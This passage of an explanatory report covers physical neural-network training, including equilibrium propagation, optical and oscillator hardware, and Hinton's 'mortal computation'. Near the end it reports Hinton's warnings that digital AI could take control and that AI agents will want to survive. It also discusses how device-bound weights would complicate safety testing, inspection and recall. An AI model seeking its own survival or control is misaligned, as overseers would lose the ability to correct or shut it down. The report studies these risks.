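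A better remedy is to nudge the output both towards and away from the target and compare the two states. With β = 0.1 this gives −0.336 and 0.667, very close to the exact values. However, a plain resistor in a circuit can only pull the output towards the target, so pushing it away takes an active component. In digital simulations by Kerjan and colleagues, a five-layer network's final error hardly changed for β between 0.0002 and 0.1, but a noisy analogue circuit could not use the lower end of that range.

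The nudge must also leave the system in the same energy valley. If it tips the system into a different valley, the difference between the states no longer measures a small change.

Connections have to be symmetric, which physicists call reciprocity. If A influences B, B must influence A equally strongly. Resistors meet this condition automatically. In an ordinary feedforward network, the hidden units influence the output but the output does not influence them, so a nudge at the output would never reach the hidden layers.

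The circuit has to settle at least twice for each training example. If it settled in a microsecond, it could train on up to 500,000 examples per second. At that rate, 10 billion examples, the number of tokens in the GPT-2 run described earlier, would take 5.6 hours. Speed therefore doesn't rule the method out, though larger circuits may settle more slowly. The circuit also has to store its free state during the nudged phase. Some designs avoid this by running two copies of the network side by side, but then the copies have to match.

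### When a device can compute its own gradient

Equilibrium propagation is one case of a more general principle. In *Unifying Physical Backpropagation*, Bösch, Gediz and colleagues (2026) start from the adjoint method, a standard way to optimise any system that obeys a known equation. The method calculates each gradient from the ordinary state of the system and an error field, which gives the sensitivity of the loss to a small force at each point and time. Engineers usually compute the error field digitally. Bösch and colleagues ask under what conditions the same hardware can produce it, with the experimenter changing only the inputs and the starting state and replaying any programmed changes in reverse order.

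| System | Sufficient conditions | How to produce the error field |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Reciprocity | Apply the error in place of the input, at full strength |
| Nonlinear, read after settling | A stable state, with reciprocity near it | Equilibrium propagation |
| Nonlinear, read while still changing | Reciprocity and reversible motion, so no friction | Reverse the motion and add a small nudge |

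Friction makes it hard to reverse a system's motion, because a pendulum that slowed down going forward would have to speed up in reverse, which it can't do unaided. Experimenters have obtained gradients physically from linear devices and from devices that settle into a steady state, but Bösch and colleagues list only proposals for doing so by reversing a nonlinear system's motion.

Their analysis also shows that an engineer has to know where each adjustable part sits and how it enters the equations, but not its present value. The rule for the resistor circuit uses the measured voltages, not the conductances, so if a resistor has drifted from 1 to 1.1 siemens, the measurements still give the correct gradient for 1.1. Bösch and colleagues leave open how much the gradient suffers when the engineer is wrong about where a part sits or how it enters the equations.

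#### Resistor networks without a nudge

The three-resistor chain is linear, so the nudge doesn't need to be small. The experimenter can replace the 3-volt source with 0 volts and feed the whole error into the output as a current of 1 ampere. The voltages across the three resistors are then −0.333, −0.333 and 0.667 volts. Multiplying each by that resistor's free voltage of 1 volt gives the exact gradients.

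In *How to Train Your Resistive Network*, Lin, Desai and colleagues (2026) work out a method of this kind for any network of ordinary resistors. It needs no second copy of the network and avoids the error caused by a finite nudge. In simulation, they trained a resistor mesh to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements, which they first compressed to three numbers. Their method and one based on nudging both reached 90 percent accuracy, but the nudging method was less stable during training.

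This is a small test on an easy data set, and the restriction to linear circuits is severe because stacked linear layers can do only what a single linear layer can. Adding diodes or transistors makes the circuit more capable but brings back the need for a small nudge.

#### Connections that are not symmetric

*Equilibrium Propagation for Non-Conservative Systems* (Scurria, Vanden Abeele and colleagues, 2026) removes the symmetry requirement by adding a correcting force during the nudged phase, proportional to how far each unit has moved from its free state. If A influences B with strength 0.8 and B influences A with strength 0.2, the correction effectively swaps the two strengths. The nudge then spreads through the network in the direction the error must travel, and for a very small nudge, the difference between the settled states gives the exact gradient.

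A second version, Dyadic EP, replaces each variable with a pair. The average of the pair carries the ordinary signal, and the difference between the two carries the error. Scurria and colleagues simulated both versions on a convolutional feedforward network, changing only how they estimated the gradient.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 90.66 |
| Dyadic EP | 90.69 |
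| Correcting force | 89.74 |
| Earlier method without correction | 10.00 |

The earlier method did no better than guessing because the nudge could not reach the lower layers. In another test, a network with asymmetric connections reached 86.8 percent accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 84.3 percent for a symmetric network trained with standard equilibrium propagation. Symmetry itself may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat.

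The extension is harder to build than to simulate. In a feedforward network, swapping the strengths requires a backward connection of equal strength for every forward one, which brings back the weight transport problem. Scurria and colleagues acknowledge that the backward connections must physically exist, and they leave the mechanism for the correcting force to future work. Dyadic EP would need twice as many physical variables.

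### How far equilibrium propagation has scaled

The largest results all come from digital simulations. The ImageNet network by Kerjan and colleagues, described earlier, came within about 1.5 points of backpropagation. Adding shortcut connections made little difference. On smaller images, their five-layer network performed about as well as backpropagation. Its error was 7.8 percent on CIFAR-10, against 8.0 percent for backpropagation, and 60.0 percent against 59.8 percent on ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

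These are predictive coding networks, which are unusually easy to simulate because a single forward pass gives their free state and, after training, they behave like ordinary feedforward networks. Resistor and oscillator networks have neither advantage. The best earlier equilibrium propagation result that Kerjan and colleagues list is from 2024, when a different kind of energy-based network, trained by Nest and Ernoult, misclassified 54 percent of the shrunken ImageNet images.

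Kerjan and colleagues suggest that physical systems may be hard to scale up more because of limits on what they can compute than because of equilibrium propagation itself. Their results support this mathematically, but the simulations left out electrical noise, device drift and component mismatch, the conditions under which a small difference between two states is hardest to measure.

Researchers have also tried the method, or close relatives of it, on real hardware:

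- resistor circuits that adjust themselves, without a processor to calculate the updates
- a memristor crossbar
- networks of elastic links
- a D-Wave Ising machine, which searches for low-energy arrangements of units that each point up or down.

Kerjan and colleagues describe all of these as very small. Some of them use coupled learning, which holds the output at a value partway to the target instead of nudging it towards the target. This is easier to build, but the updates don't generally follow the gradient of any loss function. In simulation, holding the output worked about as well as nudging on CIFAR-100 but clearly worse on the shrunken ImageNet.

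Work on language is less advanced. In *Sequence Learning Using Equilibrium Propagation*, Bal and Sengupta (2022) added a form of attention to an energy-based network and trained it to judge whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. Each task has only two or three possible answers, far fewer than the number of tokens in a language model's vocabulary. The method also requires the input to stay fixed through both phases, so the network has to receive the whole text at once and then settle. In a 2026 workshop paper, Høier, Kerjan and Scellier trained an "energy transformer" with equilibrium propagation, so attention is not an obstacle in principle. Neither paper yet gives a next-token loss that can be compared with GPT-2's.

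### Other methods, by what they must know about the device

The table compares other ways of training a physical network. Those nearer the bottom generally require less knowledge of the device.

| Method | What the engineer must know | Source of the learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a digital model | An accurate model of the whole device | Backpropagation through the model |
| Physics-aware training | A rough model of the device | The device's real output, then backpropagation through the model |
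| Optical backpropagation | Where each adjustable part acts, and the slopes of the activation functions | Light sent backwards through the device |
| Optical random feedback | Each layer's activations and slopes | The output error, scrambled by a scattering material |
| Physical Forward-Forward | Each trainable layer's inputs and outputs | A goodness score for each layer |
| Perturb and measure | The loss | Small trial changes |

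#### A digital model for the backward pass

Suppose a digital model predicts an output of 1.2, but the real device gives 1.0, which is the right answer. Training on the model alone would change the weights to correct an error the device doesn't make. Physics-aware training runs the forward pass on the device, measures an error of zero and leaves the weights unchanged. Flaws in the model can still distort the direction of an update, but they don't affect the measured error.

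According to Momeni and colleagues, this method has worked on optical, mechanical and electronic systems, including one with 10,000 parameters. It is more useful for getting accurate results from imperfect hardware than for making training cheap. The device takes over the forward pass, which accounts for 2 of backpropagation's 6 FLOP per weight. If simulating the device took no more work than running an ordinary network, the saving in arithmetic would be at most a third. Momeni and colleagues expect models of physical hardware to take more work than an ordinary network, because finer detail requires finer grids.

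#### Light that carries the error back

An optical network that only splits, delays and recombines light is linear, and light can usually travel through it equally well in both directions. The error can therefore return through the same components that carried the signal. Hughes and colleagues proposed this in a theoretical paper in 2018, and Pai and colleagues demonstrated it on silicon chips in 2023.

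The chip has to find the overlap between the forward light and the error light at each adjustable component, but detectors measure only brightness, which is the square of amplitude. Three brightness measurements are enough to calculate the overlap. If the forward light has amplitude 0.8 and the error light 0.1, their brightnesses are 0.64 and 0.01 separately and 0.9², or 0.81, when they travel together in step. Subtracting the separate values from the combined one leaves 0.16, which is twice the product of the amplitudes and gives the gradient for that component. To combine the beams, the experimenter first measures the error light leaving the input end, then sends a reversed copy of it back in with the data.

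Activation functions are the main difficulty. In the design that Pai and colleagues used, detectors turn the light into electrical signals after every layer, electronics apply the activation function, and a modulator turns the result back into light. The error needs similar electronic processing on its way back through the layers. The design therefore reintroduces the conversions that take most of the energy in optical computing.

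In 2025, Spall and colleagues kept more of the process optical by implementing the activation function with a material that becomes more transparent in bright light. The material's effect on the returning light only approximates the correct slope, so the gradient is exact through the linear layers but approximate overall. In 2026, Ashtiani and colleagues put backpropagation on a photonic chip, also with approximate slopes. The chip uses separate blocks for the forward and backward directions, so it loses the advantage of using the same physical weights for both.

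*Fully forward mode training*, a 2024 method by Xue and colleagues, instead relies on optical hardware with a suitable mirror symmetry. The symmetry means the error can enter at the same end as the data and travel in the same direction, so the experimenter doesn't need a light source and detectors at both ends. Bösch and colleagues show that this also gives an exact gradient for linear optics, provided every update preserves the symmetry.

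#### Random feedback from scattered light

Frosted glass and similar materials scatter light in a complicated but fixed pattern, which amounts to multiplying by a very large random matrix. Direct feedback alignment needs a fixed random matrix like this to send the output error to every layer. The engineer doesn't have to know its values, as long as they stay the same.

Generating feedback this way takes little energy, but the computer still has to encode the error in the light, read the result and update the weights. The method also has direct feedback alignment's poor results on language models, which it would not make up for even if the feedback used no energy.

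#### Forward-Forward on memory chips

Forward-Forward suits physical networks because it doesn't need to pass errors between layers. Researchers have tried it with optics, and *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (2026) uses it to train networks on up to 8,064 real memristors. The paper describes this as the first large-scale experiment of its kind, although the largest network trained on real memory chips has about 25 times as many weights as this array has devices.

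The paper's more useful result is a way of writing weights with pulses that stay below 1 volt and only ever lower a device's conductance. This avoids the mismatch between upward and downward steps that makes ordinary analogue training drift. After training, accuracy stayed stable for about a month, whereas the longest earlier test the paper cites for weights learned on the chip itself lasted 60 hours. Other arrays had kept their accuracy for a month or more, but their weights came from digital training, and engineers had checked each weight as they wrote it.

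#### Changing the weights and measuring the loss

Perturb-and-measure training treats the device as a black box. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) study a version called multiplexed gradient descent. All the weights vary slightly at the same time, each in its own pattern, and the chip broadcasts the resulting change in the loss. A small circuit at each weight multiplies that change by the weight's variation and averages the products over time. The average approaches the weight's gradient, as in the zeroth-order methods described earlier.

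This works on any hardware with adjustable weights and a measurable output, even if the hardware has unidentified faults, but it takes many measurements. By the simple estimate used earlier, a reasonably accurate gradient needs about one measurement per weight. At one measurement per microsecond, a chip with a million weights would need a second per update, or less than 6 hours for 20,000 updates. A chip with as many weights as the smallest GPT-2 would need about two minutes per update and about a month for all 20,000, even if each measurement covered a whole batch of text.

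That estimate is pessimistic if only a few directions matter, but it shows why the approach suits small chips best. The approach may also help correct a chip after digital training, because the weights then start close to good values.

### Machines built from oscillators

An oscillator repeats the same cycle, like a pendulum or an electrical circuit whose current rises and falls. Its phase is its position in the cycle. *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) reviews machines that compute with many such phases, often using the Kuramoto model, in which the pull between two oscillators depends on the sine of the difference between their phases:

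rate of change of θᵢ = ωᵢ + sum over j of Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, ωᵢ is its natural speed and Kᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to oscillator j. These connection strengths serve as the weights. A positive connection pulls two phases together, and a negative one pushes them apart.

If the connections are symmetric and the oscillators have the same natural frequency, their relative phases settle towards lower energy. For example, two oscillators with a connection strength of 1 and phases a quarter-cycle apart have an energy of 0, which falls to −1 as they come into step. Equilibrium propagation can therefore train such a network, and several groups have done so in simulation.

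*Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (2026) uses the same dynamics to generate images. The phases start at random, and each class of image has its own set of biases that pulls them towards a suitable pattern. The connections stay the same for every class, so a chip would not need its connections reprogrammed to switch classes.

#### Unconventional AI's Un-0

The best-funded project of this kind belongs to Unconventional AI, a start-up led by Naveen Rao, the former head of AI at Databricks. The company raised $475 million in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (2026). In June 2026 it released Un-0, an image generator. Unconventional's *Un-0* describes a model that starts coupled oscillators at random phases, lets them evolve, and decodes their final phases into an image. The company published the training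 recipe and two versions of the model, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels.

Un-0 ran on conventional hardware. Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* describes it as a proof of concept that simulates the oscillators, with purpose-built chips as the eventual goal. Training therefore also took place on digital computers, where a program can differentiate the simulated motion and apply ordinary backpropagation. Un-0 is evidence that oscillators can generate small images once someone has found good connections, but it doesn't show that an oscillator chip could find those connections itself or that training one would be cheap.

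Rao hopes for a thousandfold saving in power from the planned architecture, but according to The Next Web, the hardware did not exist when Un-0 came out. Unconventional says it aims to build chips that run AI models on much less power than graphics cards, so the target concerns running trained models at least as much as training them. The decoder and the circuits that read the phases would limit the saving for a complete machine, as surrounding circuits do for crossbars.

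Reuters reported a first test chip in October 2026. The first real test of the target would be to measure the energy a whole chip uses per image and compare it with the energy a current GPU uses to produce images of the same quality.

### Machines that use thermal noise

Thermodynamic computers use noise, a problem in most analogue designs, to produce the random samples that image generators need. Heat makes the circuit's voltages or magnets fluctuate, and the connections between them make some patterns more likely than others. A pattern's probability falls exponentially with its energy, so training lowers the energy of patterns that resemble the data.

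Such machines can also have a local learning rule. In a Boltzmann machine, a network of randomly switching units from the 1980s, the learning rule for each connection compares how often its two units agree when data fix the values of some units and when the network runs freely. If the average product of the two units' values is 0.8 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, training should strengthen the connection. This closely resembles equilibrium propagation, but it compares averages over many random states. Measuring such an average to within 0.01 takes up to about 10,000 independent samples, so the machine has to fluctuate very quickly. Bösch and colleagues leave these machines out of their theory, but note that Boltzmann machines and some newer image generators have exact local learning rules of this kind.

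Tom's Hardware's *'Thermodynamic computing' could slash energy use of AI image generation* reports an estimate by Stephen Whitelam of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that a thermodynamic computer could, in theory, generate images with a ten-billionth of the energy today's tools use. The typical energy of a thermal fluctuation at room temperature is about 4 × 10^-21 joules, around 170 million times less than an A100 uses for one 16-bit operation. Even if each physical step used only that much energy, it would have to replace dozens of digital operations to achieve a ten-billion-fold saving.

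These figures cover only the fluctuating parts. The circuits that set the connections and read the results have to work well above the noise for their signals to be reliable. The researchers acknowledge that the prototypes are rudimentary and that they do not yet know how to build hardware that could rival current image generators.

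## Mortal computation: knowledge tied to one device

Forward-Forward and perturb-and-measure training can work on a device whose exact behaviour is unknown. In 2022, Hinton argued that such methods make possible a kind of computer in which no two devices are alike and each learns to use its own peculiarities. The learned weights would work only in the device that learned them and would be lost when it stopped working, so he called this mortal computation.

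### The argument

Any working copy of a digital chip runs the same program with the same result. To guarantee this, manufacturers have to make chips very precisely, and the chips use enough power to keep every bit reliable. Hinton points out that computers needed this separation of software from hardware when people had to write out every instruction, but that a machine that learns could do without it. The argument then runs as follows:

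1. If devices don't have to behave identically, manufacturers can accept large, unknown differences in their wiring and responses. The devices become cheaper to make and can run on much less power.
2. Nobody can work out good weights in advance for a device with unknown properties, so it has to learn them itself.
3. The weights it learns depend on those properties, which makes them useless in a device that works differently.
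4. When the device fails, its knowledge is gone unless another device has learned it.

For example, suppose a network needs to multiply a signal by 0.6, but a faulty amplifier makes every result 1.5 times the correct value. Training settles on a weight of 0.4, which gives the right answer. In another device, whose amplifier makes every result only 0.8 times the correct value, the same weight multiplies the signal by 0.32, about half of what the network needs.

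Hinton claims that mortal computation may be the only way to run a trillion-parameter network on a few watts. He gives no calculation for this, and says it would require a learning procedure that runs efficiently in hardware whose details are unknown. He considers Forward-Forward a promising candidate, but says it remains to be seen how well it scales. Nobody has yet trained a competitive language model with it.

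### Passing knowledge on by distillation

A mortal device could still use distillation to pass on what it has learned. In distillation, one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher), without needing the teacher's weights or the same hardware. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed the usual version in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and others.

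A classifier computes a score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (sum over j of e^(zⱼ/T))

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Suppose the teacher is given a handwritten 2 and outputs scores of 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 0 for "7".

| Temperature | Probability of "2" | Probability of "3" | Probability of "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.005% |
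| 4 | 77% | 17% | 6% |

The teacher's probabilities show that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, information that the correct label doesn't contain. This helps the student generalise as the teacher does. The information hardly affects training at a temperature of 1, so both networks use a higher temperature during distillation.

On MNIST, the teacher got 67 of the 10,000 test images wrong. A smaller network got 146 wrong when trained alone, but only 74 when it also learned from the teacher's probabilities. In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set after they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely. They chose the size of that correction using the test set, which slightly inflates the result.

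They also trained a speech network with 85 million parameters, which sorts short stretches of sound into 14,000 classes. With all the training data, it was right 58.9 percent of the time. With 3 percent of the data, it was right 44.5 percent of the time when trained on the correct labels and 57.0 percent when trained on a teacher network's probabilities.

These students were digital networks trained with backpropagation. A mortal device would have to use one of the weaker methods, and every new device would need its own training. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which covers models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, predicts a student's loss from its size, the teacher's loss and the number of tokens the student learns from. Each token requires a forward pass through the teacher and a full training step for the student, whereas copying a file of weights requires no arithmetic.

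### Weights and outputs compared in bits

The speech network shows roughly how much information each route carries. At 16 bits per parameter, a complete copy of its weights is 1.36 billion bits. Choosing one of 14,000 equally likely labels takes 13.8 bits. The 14,000 probabilities for one example all come from the 2,560 activations of the last hidden layer, so at 16 bits per activation they carry at most about 41,000 bits.

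| What the student receives | Bits per example, at most | Examples needed to carry 1.36 billion bits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 13.8 | 99 million |
| All output probabilities | 41,000 | 33,000 |

By this count, the probabilities for 33,000 examples could hold as much information as the whole network. Hinton and colleagues used about 20 million examples, 600 times as many, and the student was still slightly worse than a network trained on all the data. They weren't trying to find the smallest number of examples needed, but the difference suggests that the main limit is how fast the student can learn rather than how much information the teacher can send. The student can't solve for the right weights directly, so it has to approach them through many small updates.

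Language carries much less. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits, according to TeamDay's lecture summary, *Geoffrey Hinton*. That is reasonable, because a token carries 4.7 bits at the GPT-2 speedrun's target loss, so a 20-token sentence carries about 95. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of a network with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they share what they have learned. That would take 10 billion sentences to send. The comparison exaggerates the copies' advantage, because much of what they exchange is repetition and noise, and because two networks could exchange output probabilities instead of sentences.

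### Saving energy and keeping the copies

Much of the energy saving may not require mortal hardware. In *Hinton*, a LessWrong post about the idea, the user the gears to ascension (2023) argues that computing in memory is enough to get the benefits Hinton imagines. Another user replied that the ability to duplicate a model is so valuable that mortal hardware would have to be several orders of magnitude cheaper to be worthwhile.

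A rough estimate suggests that calling mortal computation "the only option" is too strong. The partly analogue chip that Chen, Stouraiti and Verma modelled stores ordinary 8-bit weights that anyone can copy. One layer of Llama 2 has about 202 million weights, and the chip would use 104 millijoules to process 2,048 tokens through it, or 0.25 picojoules per weight per token. At that rate, a trillion-parameter network would use 0.25 joules per token and could process 12 tokens per second on 3 watts. Their all-digital version would process about 3 tokens per second on the same power. These figures assume a chip large enough to hold all the weights, and they ignore standby power, which could exceed a few watts by itself with so many memory cells.

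Digital chips can also keep their weights in place. The start-up Taalas builds one language model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, permanently into its HC1 chip, so every HC1 holds the same weights. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, put the chip's power use at about a tenth of what GPUs need for the same model.

Wright and colleagues expect far larger energy savings from hardware that computes through its natural physical behaviour. They calculate that light passing through a block of nanostructured glass could run a trillion-parameter network once using 100 microjoules, compared with about 1 joule on digital chips. Nobody has built such a device, and they warn that their figures for the surrounding equipment may be off by more than a factor of ten.

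The factory would fix most of the glass device's weights, but manufacturing variations would make each copy slightly different. Wright and colleagues suggest correcting this by adding small digital networks around the device or by leaving a small fraction of its parameters adjustable. Such a device would be only partly mortal, since the manufacturer could copy most of its knowledge and each device would have to learn only the corrections.

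### How well trained weights transfer

Engineers can also calibrate analogue chips to a common standard. BrainScaleS-2, a research chip with 512 analogue neurons, has many digital settings for this purpose (*Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, 2020). *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) reports that the chip's own processors can calibrate its neurons in about half a minute, and that this takes no longer in a system with many chips.

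Individual BrainScaleS-2 chips still behave differently after calibration, according to *On the Non-Associativity of Analog Computations* (2023). *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017), which used an earlier BrainScaleS system, describes training on the hardware itself as essential for networks that are sensitive to small errors.

*Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) describes swapping parameter sets among three chips that learn to play a simple game. All six swaps worked, with small differences in performance. But these parameters controlled how the chips learned, and each chip still had to learn the game itself, so the experiment doesn't show that learned weights transfer between chips.

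In *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024) simulated a network for MNIST whose last layer was an optical circuit. As Hinton's argument implies, weights that one method had adapted to a single faulty circuit worked less well on others. The network's accuracy was 92.3 percent on the original circuit and 58.6 percent on circuits with different faults.

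Sharpness-aware training, which favours weights at which small errors do little harm, largely removed the problem. Accuracy was 96.1 percent on the original circuit and 95.2 percent on the others. At each step, the program finds the small change to the weights that would raise the loss most, calculates the gradient at the changed weights, and uses it to update the original weights. If the loss rises by 50 times the squared error around a sharp solution and by 0.5 times the squared error around a flat one, an error of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss of the sharp solution and 0.005 to that of the flat one.

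Xu and colleagues also tested a small optical chip. Weights from ordinary digital training gave 80 percent accuracy at the intended temperature, but as little as 7 percent when the temperature changed by one degree. Weights from sharpness-aware training gave 97 percent and stayed accurate when the temperature changed. Weights that depend on a device's exact properties can therefore stop working even on that same device.

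Vadlamani, Englund and Hamerly (2022), in *Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware*, simulated a way to transfer a network exactly between optical chips. They train the network once, on a model of the worst chip the factory might produce. Any better chip can then compute the same function once its own settings have been calculated. The method tolerated errors up to five times larger than those in current manufacturing, but it corrects only fixed errors in one type of component, not noise.

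According to *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (2023), weights trained in ordinary floating-point arithmetic lost much of their accuracy on a new memristor chip. Weights trained with the memristors involved lost less than 2 percent on VGG-8, an image network. These results seem at first to contradict those of Xu and colleagues. They probably differ because training can come to rely on a fault that stays the same, but not on random writing errors, which change with every update.

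*Assessing the Performance of Analog Training for Transfer Learning* (2025) found that errors in copying weights hardly affect accuracy until they pass a critical level. But *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* argues that a network has to be trained, or at least fine-tuned, on the system that will run it.

That seems too strict for small, well-understood differences between chips. But Hinton's argument concerns large, unknown differences in both the wiring and the response of each part, and no one has shown that any of these methods can handle those. It is also unknown whether such irregular hardware would save much more energy than calibrated analogue chips, since researchers have trained only very small networks on real analogue memory.

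### Copies that learn together

Hinton has since concluded that digital computation has the advantage. He made the argument in a May 2023 lecture, summarised in *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2023), and repeated it in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023). Thousands of identical digital models can each train on different data and then average their weight changes, so every copy learns from all the data. A mortal device can teach another only by example, which Hinton calls slow and painful. Digital models can also use backpropagation, which scales better than any method yet found for analogue hardware.

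Developers already train many copies of a model in parallel and combine their gradients. Hinton and colleagues describe an image network at Google that trained on 100 million pictures. Many copies each calculated a gradient from different pictures and sent it to a shared server, which returned updated weights. If a thousand copies each process a million tokens, all of them can learn from a billion tokens in the time one copy takes to process a million, though the total computation doesn't fall. Combining gradients works only if each weight does the same job in every copy, which is not true of mortal devices.

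From this, Hinton infers that digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than people. People probably could not stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control, so Hinton thinks the most urgent research question is how to ensure that it never wants to. The abstract in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* adds that digital models can survive the destruction of their hardware if someone has stored their weights. In the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, Hinton guesses that digital intelligences will take over, and hopes he is wrong.

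Weight sharing explains how digital systems could come to know far more than any person, but not why they would want control. The argument that they would want it rests on a separate claim Hinton made in Shanghai in 2025, that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*).

### What uncopyable weights would change for overseers

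Little has been published on how weights tied to one device would affect oversight. The main discussion is by Wright and colleagues, applied physicists who say they are far from experts in AI safety. Most other consequences have to be inferred from how such devices would work.

**Theft and release.** A stolen file of weights would be nearly useless without the device, and a developer could not publish the weights for others to run. But Lyu (2026), in *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation*, points out that distillation can reproduce a proprietary model's behaviour without exposing its parameters. A thief who could query the device enough times could train a digital student, which anyone could then copy. A thief could also steal the digital design behind the glass devices that Wright and colleagues propose.

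A developer could back up a device's weights and restore them later, as accurately as the hardware allows. This might undo a bad update, but it would not help if the device failed. After an accident, investigators could not rerun the model on another machine.

**Testing.** Suppose a safety test has a million prompts that take ten seconds each. A thousand digital copies would finish in under three hours, but a single device would need 116 days. If the device kept learning during the test, the last answers would come from a different model than the first. Results for one device would also be weaker evidence about others. If one device in a thousand had a dangerous fault, a sample of a hundred would have only about a 10 percent chance of including a faulty one.

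Wright and colleagues suggest regular tests like those for cars, but note that nobody yet knows which failures to look for. They also expect variation and damage to make it harder to shape behaviour with human feedback or to remove unwanted knowledge from a model.

**Inspection.** Reading a device's weights may not reveal much. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) compares several ways of measuring the weights in an analogue chip, such as switching on one row at a time or all rows except one. These methods give different values because the circuits leak and interfere with one another. Even with exact values, an inspector would also need to know what the device does with each weight.

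The gears to ascension suggests scanning the chip, using a trained AI model to convert the scan for new hardware, and then correcting the copy through distillation. Inspectors could study a digital copy made this way, but they could not be sure that it shared the original's rare behaviours if these never came up during distillation.

A company can withdraw a model that runs in its own data centres by switching it off, but it would have to collect or disable mortal devices one by one. They would still be easier to recall than a leaked digital file, which people can copy endlessly. Destroying every device would destroy the model, unless someone had already distilled it into another one.

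**Learning after release.** Wright and colleagues argue that their devices might be easier to regulate than digital models, because they would be mostly fixed and could not pool what they learn. New knowledge would arrive mainly with new hardware, which people could test before release. This argument applies less well to the devices Hinton has in mind. They could not pool their weights either, but they would keep learning after release, so a device that passed a test could behave differently later.

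## What training costs, and who could afford it

Analogue chips and alternatives to backpropagation can lower only some of the costs of developing a model. Chips and staff account for most of the cost of a leading model, while electricity, which analogue hardware is meant to save, accounts for only a few percent. Ordinary training is now cheap enough that an individual can train a small language model for less than a dollar or adapt a far better one for a few dollars.

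### Where the money goes

Epoch AI broke down the development costs of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, counting both the final training run and the experiments behind it. Chips, servers and networking made up 47 to 67 percent of the total, research staff (including their shares in the company) 29 to 49 percent, and energy 2 to 6 percent. The breakdown doesn't list data as a separate cost.

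Those models date from 2020 to 2023, but electricity's share of the cost is also small in newer figures. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Spread over five years, the up-front cost is $7.6 billion a year, so running costs are about 11 percent of the cost of computing. Electricity is only part of those running costs, and its share is smaller still when the total includes staff.

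The final training run uses only a small part of a developer's computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and generating synthetic training data.

Spending has grown quickly since then. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went on training, research and internal use. Epoch AI puts spending in the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive single training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023.

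### What a thousandfold saving would do

The table applies two imaginary savings to a $100 million project, using the middle of each of Epoch AI's ranges.

| | Today ($ million) | Energy 1,000 times cheaper | All computing 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | 57 | 57 | 0.06 |
| Energy | 4 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Research staff | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| Total | 100 | 96 | 39 |

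A chip that used a thousandth of the energy would lower the total cost of training by 4 percent, or by 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range. The partly analogue chip that Chen, Stouraiti and Verma modelled would make a language model's layer about four times as energy-efficient. If it achieved the same gain in training, it would lower the total cost by 3 percent.

Low-power chips would also need less cooling and smaller power supplies. Servers make up 60 percent of the lifetime cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, according to Epoch AI, so eliminating every other cost would make computing only 40 percent cheaper. Larger savings require cheaper servers. Memory now accounts for 63 percent of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024. A training method that needed much less memory might therefore save more money than one that needed much less electricity, although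 buyers pay far more for a chip than its components cost.

In the last column, staff account for almost all of the $39 million. But a "$100 million run" often means the computing for the final run alone. The anonymous web page *J · Cost Stack* gives a rental price of about $1.50 an hour for an H100 in late 2025. This is weak evidence, but it is close to the $1.70 or so per hour implied by Karpathy's $20 run on A100s in 2024. At $1.50 an hour, and at the 490 trillion FLOP per second of the nanochat run, a final run of 10^26 FLOP would take 57 million GPU hours and cost $85 million. At twice the rental price, it would cost $170 million.

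If all computing became 1,000 times cheaper, a $100 million training run would cost $100,000, which a small company, a university department or a rich individual could pay. Finding out what to run would cost more than the run itself. It would take another $900,000 of research computing, at OpenAI's 2024 ratio of such computing to training runs, plus the salaries of people who know which experiments to try. Epoch AI points out that a follower can skip much of this by learning from the leader's results.

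### What an individual can train today

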